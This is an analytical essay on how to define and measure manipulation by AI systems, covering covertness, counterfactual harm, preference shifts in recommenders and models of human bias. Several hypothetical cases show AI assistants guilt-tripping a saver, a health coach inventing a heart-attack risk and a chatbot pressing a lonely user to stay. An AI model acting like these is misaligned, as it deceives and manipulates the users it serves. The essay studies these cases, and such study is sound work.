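Carroll and colleagues think that an influence probably has to be covert to be manipulative. They argue that someone who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't.

Nagging doesn't fit the description of either persuasion or coercion. Parents who buy a phone after a month of requests know what their teenager is doing. The nagging counts as persuasion if buying the phone is assent, even though the teenager stopped giving reasons weeks ago, and as coercion if it isn't, even though the parents could have kept saying no. Janice, who cancelled her trip to New York because her father made her feel guilty, could still have gone. Someone whose friends openly press them to smoke can also refuse.

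The claim also misclassifies some rational persuasion. A man might ask his wife not to talk about his chest pains, but she reads him the medical evidence anyway, and he reluctantly accepts that he should see a doctor. He was aware of her influence and didn't assent to it, but she hasn't coerced him, because coercion depends on the options he has left rather than his attitude to the influence. The word "meaningfully" might help with nagging by excluding assent that comes from exhaustion or guilt. But we would then have to say which pressures invalidate a person's assent, and that is much of what we wanted from a definition of manipulation.

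Klenk uses several other cases to argue that manipulation can be open. In one, taken from Gorin, two colleagues compete for a promotion, and one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he does not hide what he wants. After a stressful event she relapses, her work suffers and he gets the job.

In another example, Zaire works in online marketing and has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and that the advertisers want her money, but she still begins to have doubts. Klenk also describes Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that the radical accounts she follows on Twitter are trying to make her angry, but still becomes angrier.

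Susser and colleagues reply that open guilt-tripping or temptation is usually a failed attempt at hidden manipulation. This may be true of a clumsy guilt trip, but the rival at work never tried to hide anything, and his plan succeeded.

A defender could say instead that part of the influence was still hidden. Zaire understands targeted advertising in general but may not notice how it is affecting her on a particular evening. Klenk anticipates this reply and thinks it can't explain Marianne's case, though her anger seems no easier to observe from the inside than Zaire's doubts. His better answer is a wartime example from Krstić and Saville. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. Those soldiers know the promise is false, but the propagandists hope that the white soldiers won't realise this. Distrust spreads, and the army withdraws the African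 American units. The Americans understand the scheme, but it still works because they are unsure about one another.

The defender's other option is to deny that these are cases of manipulation. That is fairly easy with Zaire, since many people would call the adverts merely annoying. It is much harder with nagging and guilt trips, which are among the most ordinary examples of manipulation. Whitfield's version doesn't help much either because, as the Stanford entry points out, it is not obvious that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger can plausibly deny wanting the phone.

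The disclosure test would also miss these cases. Telling the parents that their teenager is nagging them gives them no new information, so the disclosure effect should be about zero. Even new information may leave some of the influence in place. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the disclosures lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics by 0.85 standard deviations but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52.

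Klenk has another objection, which doesn't depend on these examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride isn't manipulating her when she sees through it. Klenk finds it odd that whether the salesman manipulated her should depend on her reaction or on luck. He adds that the view might make victims partly to blame for failing to spot the trick, and might encourage governments to educate the public when they should be regulating the manipulators.

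This objection is less damaging than the counterexamples. It is natural to say that the salesman tried to manipulate her and failed, and Susser and colleagues say much the same. They treat attempted concealment as central but say a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware. Klenk reads them as rejecting the view that an attempt is enough, though he grants that such a view would escape the objection. The worry about blame is also weak, since a householder is not to blame for a burglary just because a better lock would have prevented it.

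### Unnoticed and innocent

An influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation, whose actions you may pay no attention to. Susser and colleagues' full definition excludes this case because the nurse neither conceals anything on purpose nor exploits a weakness in your decision-making. A tester who measures only whether people noticed an influence can't distinguish such cases from manipulation.

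Software often influences people without their noticing. A spam filter, for example, affects what its users read and whom they answer. Carroll and colleagues consider measuring covertness by how poorly people understand the way a system operates, and they suggest that many AI systems may already count as covert for this reason. By that measure, the spam filter is highly covert, and so is a chatbot that openly asks a user not to log off, because she doesn't know how it produces its sentences.

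Franklin and colleagues expect more covert influence to be more manipulative on average. They recommend covertness as a proxy but warn that it fails for guilt trips. The disclosure test gives a better result for the spam filter, because most people would presumably keep using it after being told how it works. But the lonely user already knows that the chatbot is begging her to stay, so the test would also classify the chatbot as non-manipulative.

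## Harm, and manipulation that benefits its target

A lonely user may know exactly why a chatbot is begging her to stay, but she will still be exhausted at work if she talks to it until three in the morning. This suggests looking at how an influence affects someone's life, whether or not they notice it. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues describe detecting and preventing harmful manipulation as one of the main goals of characterising AI manipulation.

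### Counterfactual harm

On the most widely accepted philosophical account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this account into a formula. If a system takes action a in context x and the outcome is y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)},

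where the sum covers every outcome y* that could have happened instead.

- U is the utility of the person affected, not the system's.
- ā is the default action that we compare with. For a drug it might be a placebo, and for a doctor's decision it might be standard practice.
- P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given everything that actually happened.
- The max keeps a difference only if the person would have been better off under the default, and otherwise puts zero in its place.

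Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit instead of the harm.

The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a trial that recorded only survival would show no difference between them. But half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have lived without it. If life counts as 1, death as 0 and no treatment as the default, the second treatment's expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, while the first's is zero. The second also has a larger expected benefit (0.4 against 0.3), so benefit minus harm is 0.3 for both. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility.

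Gains to some people don't cancel losses to others in this formula. The sponsored books in the 2026 book-buying experiment were no worse on average than the rest, but steering readers to them could still have caused expected harm. Suppose half of the readers whom the chatbot steered would have enjoyed their own choice 10 points more, and the other half 10 points less. The average effect is zero, but the expected harm is 5 points. So a definition that requires harm might cover the experiment, but a friend who sincerely recommended books without knowing anyone's taste would also cause 5 points of expected harm.

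The counterfactual is also hard to observe. A store's records show what its customers bought, not what they would have bought otherwise, so measuring harm requires a causal model of the customer. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, observational data can at least bound the average harm.

### Two cases with no measured harm

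Suppose a bank's assistant is helping a user choose between two savings funds. Both guarantee 4% a year, with the same fees and the same rules on withdrawals. She is leaning towards fund A, but the bank has told the assistant to promote fund B. The assistant tells her that the people who run B have worked hard for small savers like her and will be hurt if she turns them down. She feels guilty and chooses B. If she puts in £1,000, she will have £1,040 after a year either way, so the harm is

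max{0, 1,040 − 1,040} = 0.

The guarantee matters because, if the funds merely had the same average return, the formula would count harm in every year that A did better. It would count just as much if she had asked the assistant to toss a coin for her. Even with the guarantee, the harm would be slightly above zero if we included the unpleasantness of guilt in her utility. But a tedious form would then count as harmful too, and flattering her into choosing B might count as a benefit.

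Now suppose a health coach is talking to a smoker whose chance of a heart attack in the next year is 1 in 100. The coach tells him it is 1 in 4, and he quits. Told the true figure, he would have carried on. Rate his life after quitting at 0.8 and his life as a smoker at 0.5, and suppose that quitting was better for him however his health would have turned out. Then the harm is

max{0, 0.5 − 0.8} = 0,

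and the benefit is 0.3.

Richens and colleagues suggest training systems to maximise U − λh, where a larger λ makes a system more averse to causing harm. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to manage an $80 investment with an uncertain return. A risk-averse assistant will shrink or even cancel the investment, but it will never choose a trade that adds a certain $10, because it doesn't distinguish losses it caused from ordinary market swings. A harm-averse assistant is an improvement because it never lowers her expected return. But the harm penalty doesn't stop the coach from exaggerating to the smoker, because the exaggeration causes no harm. Exaggerating scores 0.8 − λ × 0 = 0.8 and telling the truth scores 0.5, so the coach will exaggerate however large λ is.

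Changing the definition of harm doesn't help much either. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) measures harm against a default level of utility, instead of only against a default action. In its simplest version, as Richens and colleagues describe it, an action is harmful if it leaves someone below that level when anything else the agent could have done would have left them better off. The saver could not have earned more, and the smoker would have been worse off with the true figure, so this definition counts neither as harmed.

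Advice to experts raises the same problem. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, a system can harm an expert's prediction only if the expert would have been right without the system. This makes sense as a measure of accuracy, but it assigns zero harm to a system that bullies a radiologist into a wrong answer if she would have misread the scan in a different way on her own.

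*Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) models an AI coach that motivates a person who wants a distant goal, such as a healed shoulder, but skips the exercises because they are unpleasant. A discount factor γ represents how much the person cares about the future. At γ = 0.1, a reward of 100 that is two steps away is worth only 0.1² × 100 = 1 to them now, while at γ = 0.9 it is worth 81. The coach earns reward when the person reaches the goal. It can temporarily raise γ, for example by asking the person to imagine future events as though they were happening now, or make the task feel less burdensome, for example by awarding badges.

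These are innocent methods, and Nofshin and colleagues leave the choice of method to experts in the field. Their model represents a method only by its effect on γ or on the burden. If a frightening exaggeration raised γ as much as the imagining exercise, and the two were otherwise equal in the model, the coach would have no reason to prefer the exercise.

### Bad news

The formula also gives false positives. Suppose a man asks an assistant whether the painting he inherited is genuine, and the assistant correctly tells him that it is a copy. If he now rates his life at 0.4, but would have rated it at 0.7 had he not been told, then under the formula the assistant has harmed him by 0.3.

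In the formula's defence, utility represents what people prefer, not how cheerful they are, so a man who would rather know a painful truth may have lost nothing by hearing it. But some people would rather not know, and telling one of them the truth may be tactless without being manipulative. A definition could exclude such cases by requiring something besides harm, such as concealment. It would still leave out the saver and the smoker, because adding requirements can only narrow a definition.

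### Measuring the change instead

Some researchers measure how much a system changes people without first working out whether the change is good for them. According to Carroll and colleagues, *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) equates manipulation with "any significant change in preference". By this definition, the saver, who preferred fund A and now prefers B, was manipulated, and the smoker probably was too. The same would be true if the assistant had pointed out a real advantage of B and the coach had given the true risk.

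Carroll and colleagues object that people can change without being manipulated, and that many changes are good. Their example is a news recommender that keeps its readers informed. Someone who reads that the local tap water contains lead will stop wanting to drink it. That is a large change in preference, and the kind a news service should cause. The definition also misses influence that keeps people as they are. For example, a bank that lies to a customer to stop her from leaving may manipulate her without changing anything about her.

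Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a better baseline, which is how a user's preferences would have changed without the recommender. Ideally, they would like to know how preferences develop in someone who can see and absorb all the available content. Nobody can do that, so they approximate it with a feed of random items. They then measure the distance between the two sets of preferences as

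D = Σ E[value of x_t under u_t − value of x_t under u_t^safe],

where x_t is the item that the user picks at time t, u_t is her preferences at that time, and u_t^safe is the preferences she would have had with the random feed. If she now values an angry political clip at 8 but would have valued it at 3 after a random feed, the clip adds 5 to the distance.

In a test of the idea on simulated users, one recommender learned to maximise long-term engagement, and another learned to maximise the sum of three scores. These scores measure the value of the same items under the user's current preferences, her initial preferences and the preferences she would have had with a random feed.

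| Preferences used to value the items | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After a random feed | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The engagement-only recommender pleased its users with items that they would originally have valued at about nothing. The researchers ask what this would mean if the preferences were political. The pattern looks alarming, but it might also appear in a man who discovers opera at forty and would not have wanted the tickets at twenty. The researchers also built the simulation so that shifting preferences would be rewarded, so it doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms.

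Carroll, Dragan and colleagues treat a large distance only as a reason to investigate, and they expect it to penalise some harmless recommenders. The news service would be one of them, because a reader with a random feed might never have heard about the lead. The distance can also miss manipulation. If the smoker was going to quit that week anyway, he ends up where he would have been without the coach's lie, and the distance is zero.

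The later review by Carroll and colleagues adds that choosing a baseline involves a value judgment. Some users might have become more polarised without the recommender, and it is not obvious why that outcome should count as safe. The meaning of "without the recommender" is also unclear, since the alternative could be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) suggests by its title that we also need to know what people want their own preferences to be. This would distinguish the opera lover from someone who hates how his feed has changed him.

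### Change as a means

The "delicate state" method of Farquhar and colleagues removes a system's incentive to change a person, but still lets the system respond if the person changes. In their example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, and someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. The long way round earns the agent 1 point, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short path earns 10, so an ordinary agent pushes. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, they score every action as though the person were still on the path, and the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path.

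This clears the news service if it earns the same whatever its readers come to believe. The two test cases raise the same difficulty as the maths tutor. If a developer treats the smoker's belief about his risk as delicate, the accurate and exaggerated warnings both lose their reward. Otherwise, both keep it. The same applies to the saver's feelings about the two funds.

Farquhar and colleagues also measured the side effects that remain when a system has no incentive to change users' preferences. In their simulation, users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Their method slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed each user the same topics more often. A definition based on preference change would count all of this drift as manipulation, including the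 part that no system had an incentive to cause.

### Why benefit doesn't settle the matter

The smoker is healthier but believes something false that the coach made up, and the saver has lost nothing but feels guilty about disappointing people to whom she owes nothing. On most of the philosophical accounts, the false belief and the unwarranted guilt are enough to make these cases manipulation, whatever the outcome. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, showing that a paternalistic nudge, which steers people towards what is good for them, benefits its target doesn't settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative.

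Carroll and colleagues mention organ donation as a possible case of beneficial manipulation. Requiring people to opt out rather than opt in greatly increases registrations, because opting out takes effort. Most of the benefit goes to strangers, so the donor's case may be closer to the saver's than to the smoker's.

In Gorin's example, a doctor uses the framing effect to help a severely depressed patient, so the target clearly benefits. Some readers will say that the doctor isn't manipulating anyone. Gorin suspects they say this because they assume manipulation is always wrong and see that the doctor did nothing wrong.

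In another case, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tonya has decided, freely and for good reasons, to leave an abusive partner, but she is now tempted to go back. Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. The entry suggests that it would have been better if he had found another way to help her. Similarly, if the true figure would have made the smoker quit just as surely, most of us would want the coach to use it, although the smoker's health would be the same. We might prefer this because we worry that he will find out and ignore later warnings, a harm that the formula could count. But the preference seems to remain even if he never finds out.

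Massimo Renzo's explanation is that someone who manipulates you for your own good cares about your happiness but doesn't treat you as free to choose whether and how to pursue your own ends. The manipulator aims for you to reach your goal, but you had no say in that aim.

Not everyone agrees that these cases are manipulation. In 1980 Robert Goodin proposed a test that counts interference as manipulation only if it is deceptive and goes against the person's presumed will. If a coach lies to help a smoker who longs to quit, the coach deceives the smoker without going against his presumed will, so the lie isn't manipulation on this test. Barnhill's self-interest condition is looser and probably does cover the lie, since false beliefs about one's health are typically bad for the person who holds them, even if this one wasn't.

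Benevolent cases are also a problem for Noggle's 1996 account, on which a manipulator aims at a response that he himself thinks is faulty. Gorin objects that this overlooks manipulators who sincerely think that what they get others to do is right. Noggle can still call the coach's case manipulation, because the coach thinks quitting is right but knows that "1 in 4" is false. Gorin's objection seems stronger in the case of the depressed patient, whose doctor may not want her to believe or feel anything that the doctor regards as mistaken.

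### Whether it is wrong

Philosophers who agree that these are cases of manipulation still disagree about whether they are wrong at all. On one view, manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, meaning that it counts against an action even if something else outweighs it. On this view, Irving may have been right to manipulate Tonya and still have had a reason to look for another way. On a weaker view, manipulation is only prima facie wrong, meaning that we should presume it to be wrong, but in some situations the presumption fails and the manipulation doesn't count against the action at all.

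Gorin says that the doctor's manipulation of the depressed patient is "not even pro tanto wrong", because the patient isn't responding well enough to reasons and because the doctor is steering her towards something she has good reason to do from her own point of view. The second point might also excuse the coach if the smoker wants to quit. The first probably wouldn't, unless his addiction leaves him unable to respond to an accurate warning.

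Other philosophers go further. Marcia Baron defends a view that combines the two, and on such a view, playing on an audience's emotions in a drama or misleading an opponent in a game may not be wrong. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation and deception are often benign and even valuable, and her main example is cultivating romantic love. Cohen thinks manipulation is "not even typically bad", because people constantly use it to smooth over awkwardness, for instance by calming someone's insecurities so a conversation can go well.

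All of these writers still call the influence manipulation, so the coach may have manipulated someone even if doing so was right. For the same reason, a measure of harm may be more useful for ranking cases than for identifying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that harm to the target plausibly makes manipulation worse. A safety team could reasonably prioritize a chatbot that guilt-trips people into stopping their medication over one that guilt-trips them into choosing fund B, and a legal threshold of harm can set priorities in a similar way.

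### Counting lost autonomy as a harm

The harm-based definition can be repaired by counting even beneficial manipulation as harmful. Carroll and colleagues note that one could do this because such manipulation overrides people's autonomy or rational deliberation. In the formula, we can subtract some amount k from a person's utility whenever an influence reduces their autonomy.

The repair works at once for the saver, who is now worse off by k. With the smoker it depends on the size of k, because his harm becomes

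max{0, 0.5 − (0.8 − k)} = max{0, k − 0.3}.

If k is 0.1, the harm is still zero, because the gain to his health outweighs the loss of autonomy. The more good a lie does, the more easily the formula misses it. We could make k very large or apply the formula to autonomy separately from everything else. Either way, the formula can catch both cases.

But somebody has to decide when to subtract k. The subtraction should apply when the assistant makes the saver feel guilty but not when it compares the two funds honestly, and when the coach says "1 in 4" but not when the coach says "1 in 100". Any rule that gets these cases right already separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion, so a developer who had one would not need the rest of the formula. Carroll and colleagues do something similar when they describe Kenton and colleagues' three causes (bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states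 and pressure) as notions of harm. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it puts the philosophers' criteria back into the definition by calling them harms.

Measuring autonomy without reference to manipulation would avoid this circle. The measure could be whether people still have their options and make their own choices. By that standard, though, the saver and the smoker have lost no autonomy. Sarah Buss argues that manipulation usually depends on the target making a choice, and so doesn't take away their autonomy.

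One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry is that false beliefs make people less able to achieve the goals they have chosen. This fits the false midnight deadline, but not a smoker who has chosen to quit and manages it only because of a false belief. Tonya, too, will probably have more control over her life if Irving succeeds. The entry also gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers for her.

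A defender can answer that Irving reduces Tonya's autonomy for a moment, even if he increases it over her lifetime. The defender would then have to say what she loses, even though she still has all her options and is doing what she had decided to do. The natural answer is that Irving has interfered with her reasoning.

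## Where models of human choice separate reasoning from bias

To claim that Irving interfered with Tonya's reasoning, we need some idea of how she reasons without interference. We also need this for definitions in which manipulators exploit people's biases. A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from some standard of rational judgment or choice, so someone has to choose the standard. Researchers who model human choice do this when they write their equations, and which mistakes count as biases differs from model to model.

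### Boltzmann choice

In the Boltzmann model, also called noisy rationality, people tend to pick what they value most but make random mistakes. The probability that someone picks option a is

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(x)),

where V is how much an option is worth to them, the sum covers every option x, and β measures how reliably they pick the better options. Suppose two coats are worth 2.3 and 2.5 to a customer. If β is 0, she picks at random. She picks the better coat 55% of the time if β is 1, and 88% of the time if β is 10.

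All error in this model is noise, so the customer has no systematic bias to exploit. But a store could still exploit the noise by listing the worse coat in three colours. If the customer doesn't care about colour, the model predicts (at β = 1) that she will buy the worse coat 71% of the time, up from 45% when it was listed in only one. A definition of manipulation that requires exploiting a bias would not cover this tactic.

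Repeated mistakes also distort attempts to infer what someone wants, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) point out in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. The Boltzmann model treats errors as random, and random errors should average out, so a researcher who assumes it will read a consistent error as a preference. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a more general warning about inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what someone wants from what they do. If people don't choose in the way the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined set of values, but these need not be the person's own.

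### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, allows for systematic error. It holds that people treat gains and losses differently, give too much weight to small probabilities and give too little to large ones. The perceived value of a gamble is

Σ v(x) × w(p),

where v bends the value of each outcome x and w bends its probability p. Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019), in *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, use v(x) = x^0.88 and

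w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.6.

They mention a choice between a certain $1 and a 1% chance of $100, which have the same average payoff. With their formulas, the 1% chance counts as about 5.8% and the $100 as about 57.5, so the gamble has a perceived value of about 3.3, compared with 1 for the certain dollar.

In their main example, a person chooses between two actions with uncertain results. Action a has an expected reward of 2.3 and action b has one of 2.5, but after the bending they look like 2.07 and 1.86. The person therefore prefers a, although b is better. (Wu and colleagues at one point call a the better action, but their numbers show the opposite.)

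The bias makes only a modest difference to what this person does, because Wu and colleagues also assume that people choose at random in proportion to perceived reward. The probability of choosing a is

2.07 / (2.07 + 1.86) ≈ 53%,

compared with 2.3 / 4.8 ≈ 48% for someone who saw the rewards accurately. If we fitted a Boltzmann model with β = 1 to these choices, we would conclude that a is worth about 0.1 more to the person than b. The bias would have turned into a taste.

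### How an adversary uses the gap

Someone who knows both the real and the perceived rewards can arrange a situation so that people do worse than they expect. Wu and colleagues apply this to policing. They model a criminal who moves between 35 intersections in San Francisco and is drawn to places with many recorded crimes and few patrols. A computer searches for the distribution of 400 patrol hours that gives the criminal the least real reward over 20 moves, given his distorted view of the options. The plan must also keep the chance that he reaches any of three sensitive places below 30%, and in the plan the computer found, that chance was 19.2%. Wu and colleagues don't compare this with a plan for a criminal who sees the rewards accurately, so it is unclear how much the police gained from his bias.

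They call this deception, even though nobody tells the criminal anything. A store could do something similar by replacing a $1 discount with a 1% chance of $100 off. The average cost per order would be the same, but customers who fit the model would find the chance over three times as attractive as the discount.

The store has exploited a bias if the curve w represents a mistake about the odds. But some customers may understand the odds and enjoy hoping for $100, and prospect theory describes them with the same equation as customers who misjudge the odds.

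Models of bias can also help to train persuaders. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, used equations for biased belief to simulate different kinds of listener. In one of them, listeners who neglect base rates give too little weight to what they believed beforehand, which the equation represents by raising the prior to a power below 1. Take the honest low-stock warning, which should move a customer from 20% to 69% confidence that the coat will sell out. With a power of 0.5, she ends up at

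(0.9 × 0.2^0.5) / (0.9 × 0.2^0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8^0.5) ≈ 82%.

An honest assistant would then have made her overconfident without trying to.

Cheng and colleagues built their persuasion games from old London criminal trials, in which a prosecutor tries to convince a court. Small language models trained against a variety of biased listeners shifted beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against listeners that followed Bayes' rule. The listeners were also language models, so the result doesn't show how much better the training would work on people.

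### Shortcuts that may be worth taking

Some apparent mistakes are sensible ways of saving effort. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) traces this idea to Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality. Simon argued that people with limited time, knowledge and computing power "satisfice", meaning they take the first option that is good enough. Resource-rational models go further and identify the way of deciding that gives the best result after accounting for the time and effort it takes.

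The same shortcut can be rational in one store and a bias in another, depending on how much effort it takes to compare the products. Suppose a customer gets an average value of 2.3 from choosing a coat quickly and 2.5 from comparing coats carefully. If the effort of comparing takes away 0.3, she ends up with 2.2, so she should choose quickly. If it takes away only 0.1, she ends up with 2.4, and choosing quickly is a mistake.

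Definitions based on exploited bias therefore miss a case of manipulation. Suppose a store hides its returns policy in forty pages of small print to stop a customer from checking it. This raises the effort of a careful comparison from 0.1 to 0.3. The customer is now right to choose quickly, so she has no bias for the store to exploit.

Resource-rational models also risk treating too many biases as rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that many biases might turn out to be the best use of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved, but they think this would be extremely difficult to show in practice. They also object that this explanation wrongly assumes people want roughly what evolution selected for.

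### What behaviour leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we cannot tell from a person's behaviour alone which of these models is right. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

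The person who prefers action a in Wu and colleagues' example could fit any of these descriptions.

| Description | Worth of a and b to the person | How the person chooses | Loss from choosing a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 2.3 and 2.5 | Prefers whichever looks better after the bending | 0.2 |
| Unbiased | 2.07 and 1.86 | Prefers whichever is worth more | None |
| Perverse | −2.07 and −1.86 | Prefers whichever is worth less | 0.21 |

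All three predict a preference for *a*. Someone who steers this person towards *a* is exploiting a bias under the first description and helping the person under the second.

More data would not help, because the proof already covers an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation would not reliably rule out the perverse one either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward function. They show that if one description fits, another with the opposite planner and the opposite reward function also fits, and takes hardly any more code.

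Some of the simplest descriptions of a person's choices are useless. For example, we could say that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit, or that they want to do exactly what they do. Under either description, the person never makes mistakes, so there are none to exploit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a description most of us would find reasonable has to be more complicated, because it must include how strong each bias is and when it operates. They offer this claim as a conjecture, and their results about simplicity assume a reasonable choice of programming language.

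We can judge what other people want and where they go wrong, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Information about how someone reached a decision can help too. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and decides to call. She might want to win money and have judged from her cards that she probably will. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. We could tell which explanation is right if we could read the procedure in her head and knew what its parts stood for.

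Armstrong and Mindermann also use the framework to define something close to manipulation. On their definition, an AI system overrides a person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, meaning a result far worse, by their own reward function, than the best one available. This separates informative adverts from ones that make people buy things they don't want. However, the health coach's lie to the smoker doesn't count as overriding, because quitting served the smoker well. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, the definition also wrongly counts a system as overriding someone's reward function if it merely fails to make them perfectly rational. They add that the framework does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

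### Adding assumptions and running tests

Recent work on fitting these models mostly looks for assumptions that are easy to accept. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from tasks where the researchers already know what people want. Drivers, for example, don't want to hit obstacles. If a driver hits one, we can treat the collision as an error and use it to learn how that driver errs. The method depends on people erring in similar ways in tasks where we don't know what they want, and a driver's mistakes may reveal little about how the same person chooses a pension.

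Other work adds different information about the person. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes what people pay attention to, while *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) allows for people whose behaviour changes as they learn. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the economic and machine-learning methods, mentions the more mathematical assumption that some known way of behaving has an expected reward of zero in every situation. This assumption makes it possible to identify a person's rewards exactly, but only if the model of how they choose is right.

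A researcher can also intervene rather than only observe users' choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from the results. Suppose a user visits two restaurants that serve good meals 50% and 30% of the time, but she remembers one bad meal in five as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased user with the same initial expectations whose restaurants serve good meals 60% and 44% of the time. They prove that observing such users' choices, for however long, cannot distinguish them.

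Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. If the observer deliberately causes a run of bad results at the user's favourite restaurant, an unbiased user will eventually stop going. A user with strong confirmation bias who is confident enough at the start will explain the bad results away and keep returning. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with a long enough run, the observer can tell these two users apart with as small a chance of error as desired. The same test can fail for the user who misremembers at a fixed rate.

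This test improves on passive observation, but the proof assumes that the observer already knows how an unbiased user would learn and choose. The test also requires an app to deliberately make things go badly for its users, which would raise ethical concerns if done secretly.

### The worker who kept the default pension

Suppose a company matches its employees' pension contributions. To save money, it lowers the default contribution for new staff from 8% of salary to 4%. Anyone can choose a different rate by filling in a form. A new worker keeps the 4% rate, and there are at least three possible explanations.

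| Explanation | What the worker is thinking | What the company did by lowering the default |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | 8% would be better, and she keeps meaning to change it | Exploited her failure to act on her own judgment |
| Inference | The company probably chose 4% because it suits most staff | Changed what its default seems to recommend |
| Saving effort | Finding a better rate isn't worth an evening of her time | Changed what she gets without any effort |

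The company exploits a bias only if the worker kept the default out of inertia. If she took the default as a recommendation, she reasoned sensibly from what the company did. The company may have misled her, since it chose 4% to save money, but a definition based on exploited bias would not cover this because she has no relevant bias. A definition based on deception might cover it.

If she was saving effort, the company has taken advantage of the value she puts on her time. A corner shop does the same when it charges more than a supermarket two miles away, and few people would call that manipulation. The forty pages of small print are a harder case because the store itself created the effort of reading them. The same would be true of the pension company if it made its form needlessly long.

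A record of contributions would look the same in all three cases. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) covers a related problem, that behaviour also leaves open part of what someone believes about how the world works. The company could test the explanations by telling some staff that it had picked their default at random. Workers who had taken the default as advice should then reconsider. Workers who were saving effort should act if the company made a better choice worth much more than an evening of their time. If people say they want 8% and still do nothing however much is at stake, inertia looks likely, assuming that what they say is a good guide to what they want.

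*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* provides some evidence for the inference explanation. Its four experiments, on organ donation and retirement saving, indicate that defaults work partly because they reveal what policymakers think. People who were willing to be organ donors were more likely to make donation the default when asked to play the policymaker, and other participants inferred the policymaker's view from the default they saw. Inertia and effort could still account for the rest of the effect, and the proportions may vary from one worker to another.

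### Frames that carry information

When people respond differently to beef described as "75% lean" and "25% fat", researchers usually call this framing effect a bias, because each description implies the other. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that logical equivalence is the wrong standard, because listeners also learn which description the speaker chose. If speakers tend to say "75% lean" when the beef is leaner than usual, hearing that description is evidence of leaner beef.

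Their experiments support this. In one, participants rolled a six-sided die six times and then described the results. The die had either one black side or five. When black came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side described the outcome in terms of black, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People were more likely to mention black when it came up more often than they would have expected.

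In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. They poured water from one into the other and then handed over "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup", as the experimenter had asked. They were more likely to hand over the glass that had started full when asked for a half-empty one. Listeners seem to pick up this information about the glass's earlier state even when they aren't looking for it.

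This complicates Futile Treatment, in which the doctor told Ms. Jackson that 10% of patients die. She might reasonably have taken this to mean that the treatment was unusually dangerous, or that her doctor was against it. If so, he misled her through a sensible inference, not a flaw in her reasoning. But she already knew the actual death rate, and whether 10% is unusual makes no difference to her own chances, so only a hint that her doctor was against the treatment could have given her a good reason to refuse it.

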